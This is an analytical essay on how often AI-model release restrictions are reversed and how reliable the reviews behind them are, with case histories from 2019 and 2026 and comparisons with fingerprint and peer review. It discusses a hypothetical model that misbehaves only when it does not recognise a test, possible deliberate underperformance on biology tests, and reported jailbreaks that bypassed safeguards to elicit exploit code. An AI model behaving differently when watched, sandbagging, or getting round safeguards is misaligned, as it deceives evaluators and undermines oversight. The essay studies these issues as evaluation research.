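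Suppose that Heron, the hypothetical hacking model, exceeds its instructions in 10% of the runs it does not recognise as tests, and never in those it does. If it recognises 20% of the tests, evaluators will measure a rate of 8%, but if it recognises 60%, they will measure 4%. Heron would look half as dangerous even though its behaviour in real use had not changed.

If Heron's weights and the test are unchanged, Heron should recognise about the same share of test items each time. Recognition then biases both estimates by a similar amount, so the bias mostly cancels when reviewers compare them. The comparison becomes less reliable if evaluators rewrite the tests, give Heron more time to reason, or let it search the web, because any of these could change the share it recognises. Writing new tests is the obvious way to reduce recognition, but it makes the new score harder to compare with the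 old one.

Comparisons between a model and its successor are less reliable, because new training can change how often a model recognises that it is being tested, even if the test is identical. OpenAI found that its GPT-6.2 models did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most tests of alignment, which measure whether a model behaves as its developer intends. If, to use invented figures, recognition had risen from 20% to 60% and the models behaved well whenever they recognised a test, an unchanged misbehaviour score of 8% would mean that misbehaviour in real use had doubled, from 10% to 20%. Mowshowitz likewise argues that similar scores from a more aware model mean that developers are losing ground.

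Tests of dangerous abilities have a related weakness, because a model that recognises a test might deliberately do badly on it. GPT-6.2 Astra scored slightly lower than its predecessor on some biology tests. Mowshowitz raises deliberate underperformance as a worry here but doesn't claim that it happened. Chance could equally explain a small drop, and it's impossible to tell which from the scores alone.

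### Human and AI judges

Many automated tests require a person or an AI model to make a judgment. Broadwater used an AI model to label answers as safe or harmful. At METR, people check runs in which a model may have cheated and decide whether to re-score them. If the judge changes between reviews, the result may change too.

*Adversarial Pragmatics for AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) describes a small pilot that compared an AI judge's labels with the human author's on 54 answers. The judge agreed with the author about safety risk on 72% of them, but missed all 11 answers the author had labelled risky. Giving every answer the most common label would have produced 80% agreement. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.14, where 0 means no agreement beyond chance and 1 means perfect agreement. The judge was a small model grading partly its own work, so a better one might do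 much better. Still, the example shows that an overall agreement rate is a poor guide when dangerous answers are rare.

Experts also disagree with each other, and a benchmark called TASTE shows by how much. To build it, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, asked AI safety researchers to score research proposals that an AI model had written. Four researchers scored each group of proposals alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The authors estimated how often researchers from different pairs would prefer the same proposal:

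| Which preferences | Estimated agreement |
|---|---|
| Before discussion | 53% |
| After discussion, strong confidence only | 68% |
| After discussion, strong confidence, scores at least two points apart (the final 92 comparisons) | 77% |

The paper's human benchmark is the 77%, but 53% is closer to what a company would get by asking two experts for a quick opinion, and is hardly better than chance. By the disagreement formula, two experts who each had a 62% chance of choosing the more popular proposal would agree 53% of the time. Some disagreements were about how well a technique would work. Others arose because a researcher had misread a proposal, which discussion can easily fix.

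The improvement from 68% to 77% is different because it comes from leaving out the close calls. Reviewers of a restricted model can't leave those out, because they are the decisions most likely to flip. Judging research proposals is also a different task from judging risk, and resembles a re-review mainly in that experts must weigh an argument without an answer key.

AI judges did worse than the researchers. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the final labels 60% of the time, though it reached 69% on 74 pairs of proposals that answered different research questions. Baig and colleagues report that Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both were among the leading models on general tests of AI agents. Each score has a margin of roughly ten percentage points, so the ranking of the models is uncertain. Still, a model that is strong at other work isn't necessarily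 a good judge, so a company that replaced its AI reviewer with a more capable model could get different verdicts that are no better.

Staff surveys are even weaker evidence. In informal polls at Anthropic in October, employees estimated that the latest model let them work up to 12 times faster. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR considered the polls very weak evidence, partly because people had answered with little effort and partly because speeding up one person's work speeds up the whole company by less. Anthropic also surveyed its staff for its February assessment of Claude Opus 4.6, an assessment that had become more subjective than the company liked. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) refers to research showing how hard it is to get calibrated answers to such surveys, meaning answers whose confidence matches how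 often they are right.

One inexpensive check would be to ask the same people the same questions a few weeks later. The company would have to ask everyone again, because if it asked only the most alarmed, regression to the mean would make their second answers look calmer.

### Changes that reviewers missed

A verdict can also repeat when it should have changed. In its August 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic said that AI had made its research significantly faster, but probably not twice as fast as without AI, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). The company still rated the risk from automated research as low, but it was less confident than in February because its best tests of AI's ability to automate research had saturated, according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

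METR worked inside Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, studying internal data and interviewing staff. It concluded that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. In a separate review in November, METR found that the August report had understated the acceleration.

Anthropic compared its research pace with what it would have been without AI help, while METR compared recent progress with an earlier period. Infobae reports that METR found a speed-up of 1.9 times on Anthropic's own index of test results and attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI. If that share applies to the 0.9 increase over the earlier pace, AI help accounts for a speed-up of about 1.7 times. Anthropic's statement that its research was "not yet twice as fast" may therefore have been literally true, even though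 the pace had nearly doubled.

Three other estimates from the same autumn rise in sequence, but they are poor evidence that research sped up further during those weeks. Anthropic estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times in its documentation for Claude Opus 5.5 and 1.7 times in its documentation for Haiku 5.5, and METR then estimated 1.9 times. METR explained that its figure was higher than the one for Haiku because it included models that Anthropic had not yet released. METR's 95% interval, 1.5 to 2.8, also covers all three estimates.

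The conclusion depended heavily on which models the analysts included. Mowshowitz (thezvi), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that anyone looking only at public models could argue that the pace had not changed, apart from one jump when Mythos appeared. Ten independent teams with only public data might all have reached that same wrong conclusion.

Even METR's access didn't settle whether Anthropic had crossed its own threshold of a doubling, because the range of 1.3 to 3 includes values above and below 2. After reading the findings and Anthropic's policy, Ajeya Cotra of METR thought the company had already crossed it. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, agreed with many of METR's conclusions but wrote that it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up research, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development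 Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* also discloses an eleven-month gap in Anthropic's classifiers that the company had not noticed earlier, and retroactively raises the company's rating of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons. Reviewers who assumed during those months that the classifiers were working would have repeated the mistake at every review until somebody checked the safeguards directly.

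### Repeating a whole decision

Each of these studies repeats only part of a review. To learn how often complete reviews would reach the same restriction decision, a company would have to give two teams the same evidence and standard and have each decide independently whether to restrict the model. Researchers in other fields have run similar experiments, for instance with fingerprint examiners and reviewers of scientific papers.

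METR's outside reviews of Anthropic's reports partly show whether expert verdicts repeat. METR reviewed the company's February argument about automated research (METR, 2026) and its report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6, which Anthropic supplied unredacted (METR, 2026). After Anthropic revised these documents, METR updated each review and added an appendix on what had changed. A later reader can therefore see whether METR changed its mind because the argument had changed. But the two organizations' assessments are not independent, because METR began from Anthropic's own argument. If Anthropic had left out an important risk or chosen a weak test, METR could easily have overlooked the same thing.

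The November study was more independent, since METR reached its own conclusions from the internal data, but others can't easily repeat it. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most useful, saying it could help other developers go faster. McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check but still thought they were the right decision.

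## How often restrictions have been reversed, and why

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a text-generating model, but withheld the full version. The company feared that people would use it to mass-produce fake news, spam and impersonations. Jack Clark, its policy director at the time, expected the technology to be good enough for disinformation or propaganda within a year or two, according to *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, an article from the British defence think tank RUSI.

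GPT-2 came in four sizes, measured in parameters (the numbers that make up the weights). OpenAI published the smallest at once and the others over the next nine months:

| Date in 2019 | Size published | Evidence OpenAI gave |
|---|---|---|
| 14 February | 124 million parameters | Samples of the full model's writing, which OpenAI thought good enough to misuse |
| May | 355 million | Less risk of misuse than with the full model, and many others could already train something similar |
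| 20 August | 774 million | Six months of research with outside partners, and talks with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2 |
| 5 November | 1.5 billion (the full model) | No strong evidence of misuse so far, and readers found its text only slightly more credible than the 774-million version's (6.91 against 6.72 out of 10) |

In February OpenAI had promised to discuss its strategy publicly again in six months, and it published a follow-up with the August release. It planned to publish the full model within a few months, unless its partners' findings or misuse of the 774-million-parameter version changed its mind.

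The full model was the same in November as in February, but the case for withholding it was weaker. Two days after the August release, two graduate students from Brown University published their own version of the full model, so releasing OpenAI's would add less to what people could already get. OpenAI had also had 11 weeks to look for misuse of the August model, which was nearly as good. That search could not show much, because the company could not see what people did with downloaded weights. The credibility scores are better evidence, since they measured how much more convincing the full model's text was than the August model's.

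### Anthropic's Mythos models

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and limited it to about 50 organisations that build or maintain important software. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model was better than all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. The company had no plans to make it generally available. It wanted to develop safeguards first and test them on a less dangerous model.

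On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, most of them with software so widely used that an attack could affect over 100 million people. General release still seemed some way off. Anthropic wrote in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that a general release would need highly robust safeguards, which it and, as far as it knew, every other developer had "yet to develop".

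One week after its 2 June announcement, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public with what it called its strongest safeguards ever. It gave Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, to a small number of Glasswing partners. Fable 5's safeguards would have taken more than a week to build, and Anthropic had doubled the number of staff working on them during the previous month, so the work was probably almost finished by 2 June. But the company may also have settled for weaker safeguards than it intended in early June. The two possibilities are hard to tell apart because Anthropic had not published a measurable standard for the safeguards.

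Three days later, on 12 June, the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both models for "any foreign national, whether inside or outside of the United States" (quoted by RUSI). According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), researchers at Amazon had reported a way round Fable 5's safeguards, which they used to get the model to identify several software flaws and write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

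On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to some American organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure. Fatimah (2026) reported in *US allows partial release of Anthropic's Mythos AI model* that there were more than 100 of them and that officials did not reveal how they had chosen them. Four days later the government lifted the export controls altogether, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July.

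Lutnick attached conditions. Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks, report malicious activity, and cooperate on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models. He said the department could reimpose the controls if the company broke its commitments or circumstances changed (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). Mythos 5 remained restricted after 30 June, and Anthropic was still negotiating with the government over access for its foreign partners.

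Since then Anthropic has widened access several times. On 21 August it added Mythos 5 to Claude Security, a product that scans customers' code for flaws (Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*). In October it set up three access tiers for vetted security professionals, all of which included a newer model, Mythos 5.1 (Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program*, 2026). Version 5.2 followed on 9 November. By the end of November, verified security teams in the US public sector could use it through a government cloud service (Anthropic's *Verified U.S. public sector cyber defenders can now find and fix hidden*, 2026).

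The public version has become less restrictive too. In early testing, Fable 5.2 blocked about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1, including about 60% fewer in cybersecurity and 40% fewer in biology, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Anthropic considers the new safeguards as robust as the old ones. If that is right, the filters have become better at recognising harmless requests. But versions 5.1 and 5.2 are new models, so apart from the August step, these changes are not re-reviews of the models the government restricted in June.

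### Why the export controls ended

Anthropic gave two main reasons why Fable 5 was safe to bring back, but the second partly weakens the first. The first was that a new filter blocks the technique in the Amazon report in over 99% of cases. The second was that the technique had not been dangerous. Anthropic found that weaker models could identify the same flaws, and that all eight models it tried, including its own small Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration of an exploit. If the technique gave attackers nothing new, blocking it made Fable 5 hardly any safer, because in the earlier formula, R = N × p × D, the filter lowered p for attempts whose D was already close to zero.

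The filter could still have prevented something worse if someone had extended the technique to more dangerous tasks. Anthropic's figure doesn't measure this, because it covers only the specific technique in the report. The figure is also uncertain, since CyberScoop's *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic’s Mythos, Fable* gives it as 99.9%. If attempts were independent, an attacker who made 100 of them would have a 63% chance of getting at least one past a 99% filter, but only a 10% chance with a 99.9% filter. Anthropic says that whatever gets through is not detailed enough to help in an attack.

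The comparison with weaker models is the stronger evidence. Anthropic had an obvious interest in the result, but officials had the Amazon report and could have run the same test. CyberScoop also found it odd that the government had acted on abilities that were, by all accounts, not cutting-edge. This evidence points more to a mistake on 12 June than to a change in risk by 30 June.

According to Anthropic, CAISI, the US government's AI testing body, tested both the old and the new safeguards, and CAISI's researchers agree that the safeguards are "extraordinarily strong". If the old safeguards were already that strong, CAISI's verdict is a reason to think the order was unnecessary. Anthropic gives no figures from these tests, so readers can't tell whether the new safeguards did better.

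The filter also cannot explain the partial approval of 26 June. The company built it for Fable 5, but the first model to return was Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards. The government must have based that decision mainly on who the users were. Vetted partners had also been the only outside users of Mythos 5 before the order, so officials were partly undoing a restriction that had been too broad.

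Politics may have influenced the order and its withdrawal. The Department of War had labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk earlier in the year, and the two were still in litigation. According to RUSI, Trump said after a G7 meeting in June that the company was no longer a national security threat. Some of the conditions in Lutnick's letter, such as cooperation on future models, had little to do with the reported bypass and look more like bargaining terms. But hostility to one company can't be the whole explanation, because the government also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 in the same month.

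Most likely, officials took the Amazon report too seriously at first, learned over two weeks that its finding was minor, and lifted the controls once they could point to a new filter and a set of promises as results. This is a guess, because the government has not published its reasoning.

Chatham House, a British foreign-affairs institute, calls the government's approach volatile in *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) and argues that the unpredictability is bad for investors and does not improve security. The European Union, for example, was offered Mythos in early June after weeks of negotiation and lost it within days. Christopher Padilla, who ran export administration under George W. Bush, welcomed the end of the controls but also called the policymaking ad hoc and transactional in a LinkedIn post quoted by CyberScoop.

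Lifting the controls on 30 June can be defended because the safeguards had improved since the controls were imposed. But that improvement does not justify the decision to impose them, which may still have been volatile. The government acted three days after launch, on the strength of one report, and officials could have first asked whether older models would do the same things.

Part of the problem was that companies and governments had no agreed way to rate how serious a bypass was, so officials had no standard for judging the Amazon report. Anthropic has since begun drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would score a bypass on how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easily people could find it. The Amazon technique would have scored low on added ability,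 if Anthropic's tests were right.

### Thirteen days of GPT-5.6

OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 on 26 June 2026, the same day the government allowed the partial return of Mythos 5. GPT-5.6 is a family of three models, of which Sol is the most capable. At the government's request, OpenAI offered all three to only about 20 companies that the government had approved, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions*. OpenAI had expected that it might have to stagger the release, but not that it would need government approval for each customer.

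OpenAI objected openly in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), writing that such a process should not become the long-term default because it kept the best tools from defenders and other users. The company complied with the request because it saw this as the quickest route to a general release, which it expected within weeks.

That release came on 9 July. CAISI had run more tests first, and OpenAI had kept technical experts in Washington to answer questions, a source told Axios (*Scoop*). The source described the outcome as a green light. A White House official denied this, saying that the government neither requires nor grants permission and that the company chose the timing. On the official's account, there was no government decision to reverse. Still, the approval of individual customers in June had limited who could use the models, whoever made the decision.

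OpenAI published a safety report, which it calls a system card, at each date. The two provide an unusually good chance to see what evidence had changed. They include OpenAI's tests of the monitor that watches for dangerous requests and answers, with recall meaning the share of risky examples that it catches:

| | OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026), 26 June | OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), 9 July |
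|---|---|---|
| Recall in cybersecurity, overall | 81.6% | 80.6% |
| Recall in cybersecurity, requests | 71.6% | 74.9% |
| Recall in cybersecurity, answers | 81.0% | 79.8% |
| Recall in biology, overall | 94.8% | 94.8% |
| Success of the best automated bypass, after fixes | 0% | 0% |
| Outside tests in the safeguards section | None described | Four private organisations and the UK's AI Security Institute |
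| OpenAI's conclusion on the safeguards | Sufficient for the preview | Sufficient for general release |

The monitor's scores barely changed, and the one-point fall in its overall cybersecurity score is probably chance. If each test used 1,000 separate examples, for instance, two results for an unchanged monitor could differ by more than three points. Yet OpenAI expanded access from about 20 companies to everybody. General release creates far more opportunities for misuse, so these scores can't justify it unless OpenAI already thought in June that the safeguards were good enough for the public.

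The new evidence in the July card comes from outside testing and is mixed. Four private organisations attacked the safeguards for more than a month from 3 June, and OpenAI dealt with all their findings before launch. But the UK's AISI found universal jailbreaks for cybersecurity in every round, often within hours, and the jailbreaks appeared to leave the model's abilities intact. OpenAI worked to fix the ones it knew about, but AISI expected to find more.

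A criminal would probably need longer than AISI's testers, who could read the monitor's reasoning and the exact wording of OpenAI's policy, and who saw immediately which messages the classifiers had flagged. Still, a reader who had only the two cards would learn more about the safeguards' weaknesses from the second than from the first.

The card's section on safeguards does not mention CAISI, whose tests preceded the supposed green light. It reports that Sol's cybersecurity safeguards block roughly ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those of previous models, but that figure does not compare Sol with the preview version. OpenAI bases its public summary on an internal report containing details that it considers unsafe to publish. Outsiders can't use the tests that mattered most to the government to decide whether the risk had changed, even if those tests were excellent.

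OpenAI probably didn't change its mind, since it already wanted a general release in June and expected one soon. Fixes during the preview may have lowered the risk, but the decisive change seems to have been that the government no longer wanted the company to wait.

### Restrictions that lasted

OpenAI launched GPT-Rosalind, its model for biology and drug research, on 16 April 2026 for approved business customers in the United States (OpenAI, *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research*, 2026). In June it extended access to approved organisations worldwide (OpenAI, *Introducing new capabilities to GPT‑Rosalind*). The model left preview on 11 September, but organisations still need approval. They must be doing legitimate research with a clear public benefit, supervise it properly, and limit the model to approved users in secure systems.

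OpenAI also made the model more capable at the time of the June expansion. On a test of helping with real laboratory procedures, the updated version scored 63.2%, against 55.8% for the general-purpose GPT-5.5. More users and a more capable model would both tend to raise the expected harm. The increase may have been tiny, since approved drug companies are unlikely to build weapons, but it would be hard to argue that OpenAI loosened the restriction because the model had become safer.

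By 30 October there was a new version, GPT-Rosalind-6. The contents list of OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026) still includes a section on trust-based access, so the restriction seems to apply to the whole product line.

Voice Engine, which imitates a person's voice from a 15-second recording, stayed restricted for longer. OpenAI previewed it in March 2024 and limited it to a few partners because of the risk of impersonation. A year later, OpenAI was still testing the model with a small group. Its status at the end of 2026 is less certain, so it counts here only as a restriction that lasted at least a year.

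GPT-5.4-Cyber is even harder to follow. OpenAI announced this version of GPT-5.4 for defensive security work in mid-April 2026, two days before GPT-Rosalind, according to *OpenAI launches AI model GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research* in The Indian Express. By June RUSI was discussing GPT-5.5 Cyber, and in November OpenAI offered GPT-6 Cyber to selected customers. The company may have withdrawn the oldest of these models or left it on its original terms, but in either case its customers could request better ones.

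### The public record

The table below includes cases with a named model, a publicly stated restriction, and either a later decision about that model or good evidence that the restriction continued. The release of a successor does not count as a later decision. GPT-5.4-Cyber is omitted because it is unclear whether there was a later decision about it or what its current terms are.

| Model | Earlier and later decision | Time between | Direction | Stated reason | What had changed | Scheduled? |
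|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (355 million) | Withheld February 2019; published May | 3 months | Ended | Less dangerous than the full model | Others could train similar models | No |
| GPT-2 (774 million) | Withheld February 2019; published 20 August | 6 months | Ended | Research with partners | New research, replicas by other groups | Yes, roughly |
| GPT-2 (full) | Withheld February 2019; published 5 November | 9 months | Ended | No strong evidence of misuse | Public replica, experience with smaller versions | Planned, but no date |
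| Mythos Preview | About 50 partners 7 April 2026; about 150 more 2 June | 8 weeks | Loosened | More critical software to defend | First partners' experience | No |
| Fable 5, Mythos 5 | Launched 9 June; barred to foreigners 12 June | 3 days | Tightened | National security | Report of a bypass | No |
| Mythos 5 | Barred 12 June; over 100 US organisations 26 June | 2 weeks | Loosened | Users defend critical infrastructure | Report reviewed, users approved | No |
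| Fable 5, Mythos 5 | Barred 12 June; controls lifted 30 June | 18 days | Loosened | Anthropic's commitments | New filter, more tests | No |
| GPT-5.6 | About 20 companies 26 June; general release 9 July | 13 days | Loosened | Safeguards sufficient | More tests, some fixes | Planned, but no date |
| Mythos 5 | Vetted partners; added to Claude Security 21 August | 7 weeks | Loosened | Help for more defenders | New product | No |
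| GPT-Rosalind | Approved US customers April; worldwide June | 7 weeks | Loosened | Wider benefits to research | More capable version | No |
| GPT-Rosalind | Approved customers June; same rule 11 September | 3 months | Kept | Protection against misuse | End of preview | No |
| Voice Engine | Few partners March 2024; still few March 2025 | 1 year | Kept | Risk of impersonation | Little announced | No |

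Whether a restriction is labeled "ended" or "loosened" depends on what counts as the restriction. For example, GPT-5.6 went on general sale, but OpenAI still reserves some of its abilities for approved users.

Ten of the twelve rows are reversals, and nine of those ten made access easier. Developers often start with a small group and plan to add more, so many first decisions can only be loosened unless something goes wrong. The nine reversals therefore don't show that developers always overestimate risk at first.

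### What caused the reversals

A reversal can come from real change in the risk, new evidence, a new standard, error in an assessment, or outside pressure. Sorting the ten requires some guesswork, because in most cases only the decision-makers have seen the full evidence:

| Reversal | Likeliest main source | Other possible sources |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, three releases | New evidence about the models' effects | Real change, as replicas reduced the marginal risk |
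| Mythos Preview, June | New evidence from the first partners | A standard that gave more weight to defenders' needs |
| Order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Error in judging the Amazon report | New evidence, outside pressure |
| Partial return of Mythos 5 | New evidence that the order was too broad | Outside pressure |
| End of the export controls | New evidence that the bypass was minor | Real change from the filter, outside pressure |
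| GPT-5.6 general release | Outside pressure, which had caused the restriction and then eased | Real change from fixes, new evidence from CAISI |
| Mythos 5 in Claude Security | A standard that gave more weight to defenders' needs | Real change, if the product limits misuse |
| GPT-Rosalind, June | A standard that gave more weight to research | New evidence from the first customers |

On this reading, no reversal came mainly from a real change in risk, though such changes may have contributed to six of them. The GPT-2 releases are the most debatable cases. Someone who counts only marginal risk could argue that the public replica was the main reason to publish the full model in November, which would make that release a response to a real change in risk.

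The last two rows are also doubtful, because neither company announced a new standard. Both emphasised what wider access would achieve, rather than claiming the risk had fallen. They may have planned these steps from the beginning, in which case neither company changed its mind. A company can think 200 vetted customers would be safe and still begin with 50 to see how the model performs.

There is little sign that random variation in test scores caused any of the ten. Nobody cited a score that had crossed a limit between two rounds of testing, as Heron's did in the earlier example. The June order, the clearest candidate for error, involved a misjudgment about one report. Comparing Fable 5 with older models on the same tasks exposed the misjudgment, which repeating the model's usual capability tests would not have done.

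Measurement error could still have contributed without anyone noticing. If CAISI's first assessment of GPT-5.6 overstated the risk by chance, a second would tend to find less risk, and officials might reasonably have described the difference as progress. Checking this would require both sets of results.

### Whether a calendar produced any of them

The 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2 is the only model in the table whose restriction ended at a review with a date set in advance. In February 2019, OpenAI promised to discuss its strategy in six months, and it did so almost exactly on time, but it had not committed to reconsidering each model. At the same review, OpenAI renewed its decision to keep the full model private.

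None of the 2026 reversals came from a scheduled review. A reported bypass led to one reversal, negotiations between companies and the government led to three, and developers widened access in the other three when they were ready. GPT-5.6 was expected to be released within "the coming weeks", but OpenAI set no decision date in advance.

Scheduled reviews would hardly have had time to cause the seven changes in 2026, which all came within eight weeks of the earlier decision, half of them within about 18 days. Anthropic's Risk Reports come every three to six months, so a report could have confirmed or explained a change afterwards but would usually have been too late to start it.

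The record can't show whether periodic re-review works, because it consists mostly of triggered decisions and planned expansions, where someone already had a reason to change the terms. Reviews held only because they were scheduled might produce far fewer reversals, and a larger share of those reversals might result from error.

### Why there is no reliable reversal rate

Dividing the ten reversals by the table's twelve rows gives a rate of 83%, but this figure is almost meaningless because it depends on which decisions to keep restrictions are counted. The table omits three such decisions about GPT-2, when OpenAI held back two model sizes in May 2019 and one in August. Adding them lowers the rate to 67%. If companies also made 40 routine decisions to keep restrictions and never announced them, the rate would be 18%, close to the 15% that error alone produced in an earlier example.

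The figure of 40 is made up, but outsiders do have trouble seeing reviews that leave a restriction in place. Companies have little reason to announce these reviews, and journalists have little reason to cover them. Reversals are much more visible because customers gain or lose access. OpenAI could have reviewed Voice Engine every month since 2024, or never, and outsiders would have seen roughly the same thing.

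Fifteen decisions would be a small sample even if the list were complete. If they were independent and chosen at random, the 67% reversal rate would have a 95% interval of about 38% to 88%, but they are neither. Four of the ten reversals concern Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and three of those four followed from the same dispute over one report. Three more are stages in the release of GPT-2. Counting the stages differently would change the rate.

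Secrecy makes it harder to work out how many reversals reflect real changes in risk. The government has not published CAISI's results for GPT-5.6 or its reasons for choosing the organisations that could use Mythos 5. Developers are right to withhold some details, since a full account of how a safeguard fails could help people get round it. But without the evidence, outsiders have to rely on explanations from people who have an interest in how the decision looks. For example, a company that wants customers back will emphasise the new filter, and an official who ordered a restriction won't want to call it a mistake.

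Developers replace many restricted models before anyone has to decide whether to keep the restriction. Anthropic moved from Mythos Preview to Mythos 5.2 in 216 days, or one new model about every ten weeks. A review of Mythos Preview after six months would have fallen on 7 October, one day after the company invited security teams to apply for Mythos 5.1. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra in September and has since released GPT-6.2 Astra, so it has little commercial reason to return to the older model. The restriction on a model like this may never end, but it should count as a renewal only if someone reconsidered it.

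## What other fields have learned from repeated review

Nobody has re-reviewed enough restricted AI models to show how often a second decision would differ if nothing had changed. Other fields have many more cases. Some researchers have given experts the same case twice, and others have followed thousands of people for years to see whether new measurements were worth taking. In the United States, re-reviews of disability benefits went so badly that Congress rewrote the test that reviewers had to apply.

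### The same fingerprints, seven months later

A fingerprint examiner compares a mark from a crime scene with a known person's print and declares a match, excludes the person or calls the comparison inconclusive. Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues (2012), in *Repeatability and Reproducibility of Decisions by Latent Fingerprint Examiners*, had 72 examiners each re-judge 25 pairs of prints they had first judged about seven months earlier. The examiners did not know they had seen the pairs before. The prints were the same both times, so any change in a decision came from the examiner.

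Fingerprint examiners repeated about 90% of their matches and about 90% of their exclusions. Most of the changed answers became "inconclusive" rather than the opposite conclusion. The changes were concentrated in a minority of pairs. Among 389 pairs that came from the same finger, examiners had originally been unanimous on 257 about whether to declare a match, and someone later changed their mind on only two of those. Someone changed their mind on 44 of the other 132 pairs. Examiners also had some idea which of their answers were unreliable. They repeated 92% of the matches they had rated as easy or moderate, and 69% of those they had rated as difficult.

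The time between examinations made little difference. During the original test, examiners sometimes saw the same crime-scene mark twice, typically about a week apart. They changed their minds about whether it was good enough to support a match 8% of the time, compared with 10% after seven months. If a company reviews a model in January and July and gets two different answers, the six months between the reviews may explain little of the difference.

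The second round was also no more accurate than the first. Examiners re-examined 226 true matches they had wrongly excluded and corrected 70% of these mistakes. But they also wrongly excluded 24 of 792 true matches that they had not excluded before. After adjusting for the mix of pairs, Ulery and colleagues found no significant net change in the error rate. A later verdict deserves more trust if it rests on better evidence or methods, but not just because it is later.

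Asking a different examiner works better than asking the same one again. Ulery and colleagues estimate that a second examiner who did not know the first one's answer would have caught 81% of the wrongful exclusions. Some examiners made a disproportionate share of these mistakes, so a randomly chosen colleague was likely to make fewer.

These rates don't apply directly to AI, or even to ordinary police work, because the researchers chose difficult prints and left out the checks that laboratories normally make. The pattern of reversals is more useful than the 10% figure. When nothing about a case has changed, reversals happen mostly in borderline cases, and experts can partly predict which decisions will be reversed.

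### Two committees for one paper

Fingerprint examiners answer a narrow question. Deciding whether to restrict a model is more like deciding whether to publish a scientific paper, because a committee has to weigh several kinds of evidence without an agreed formula for combining them.

NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, has twice sent about a tenth of its submissions to two separate committees. In 2014 the committees disagreed about whether to accept 43 of 166 papers, or 26%. In 2021 they disagreed about 203 of 882, or 23% (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023, *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary as the Field Has Grown?*). If each committee had accepted papers at random at the same overall rate, they would have disagreed about 35%.

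A 23% disagreement rate may sound tolerable, but about half of the papers that one committee accepted would have failed with the other. The list of accepted papers is short, so a modest number of disagreements changes much of it. Beygelzimer and colleagues also calculated what would happen if the conference were more or less selective:

| Papers accepted | Acceptance rate | Accepted papers the other committee would turn down | The same figure if committees chose at random |
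|---|---|---|---|
| Only those picked for talks or special mention | 3.1% | 89% | 97% |
| All except borderline acceptances | 16.0% | 63% | 84% |
| The actual decisions | 22.7% | 51% | 77% |
| Borderline rejections as well | 34.4% | 43% | 66% |

At the most selective level, the committees chose 29 and 25 papers, with only three in common. They still gave the same verdict on 94% of all papers, because nearly every paper failed to make either list. Similarly, if a developer restricts only its few most alarming models, two teams might agree about almost every model and still produce quite different lists of the ones to restrict.

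The committees' ethics flags come closest to a judgment about risk. Reviewers could flag a paper for ethics review but were often unsure which papers to flag. One committee flagged 23 papers and the other 22, but only three papers were on both lists. Chance alone would have produced an overlap of about 0.6 papers, but the improvement over chance is small in practical terms, and a paper's chance of getting an ethics review depended heavily on who read it.

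Some of the disagreements had identifiable causes. The conference later showed committee chairs the other committee's reviews and received comments on 99 of the disputed papers. In 48% of the responses, the chairs said that the paper was borderline and could have gone either way. In 45% they stood by their own decision, and in 7% they thought the other committee had been right. Sometimes one committee had found an incorrect proof or closely related earlier work that the other had missed. A reversal for that reason corrects the first decision, even though the paper is unchanged. On 24 papers, each committee was unanimous but they reached opposite verdicts, so unanimity within one panel does not guarantee that a second panel would agree.

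Cortes and Lawrence (2021), in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, tried to explain the 2014 disagreements. They divided the variation in reviewers' scores into quality that all reviewers recognised (a variance of 1.28), each reviewer's general strictness (0.24), and each reviewer's personal opinion of the paper (1.27). After they adjusted for strictness, about half of the remaining variation was personal opinion.

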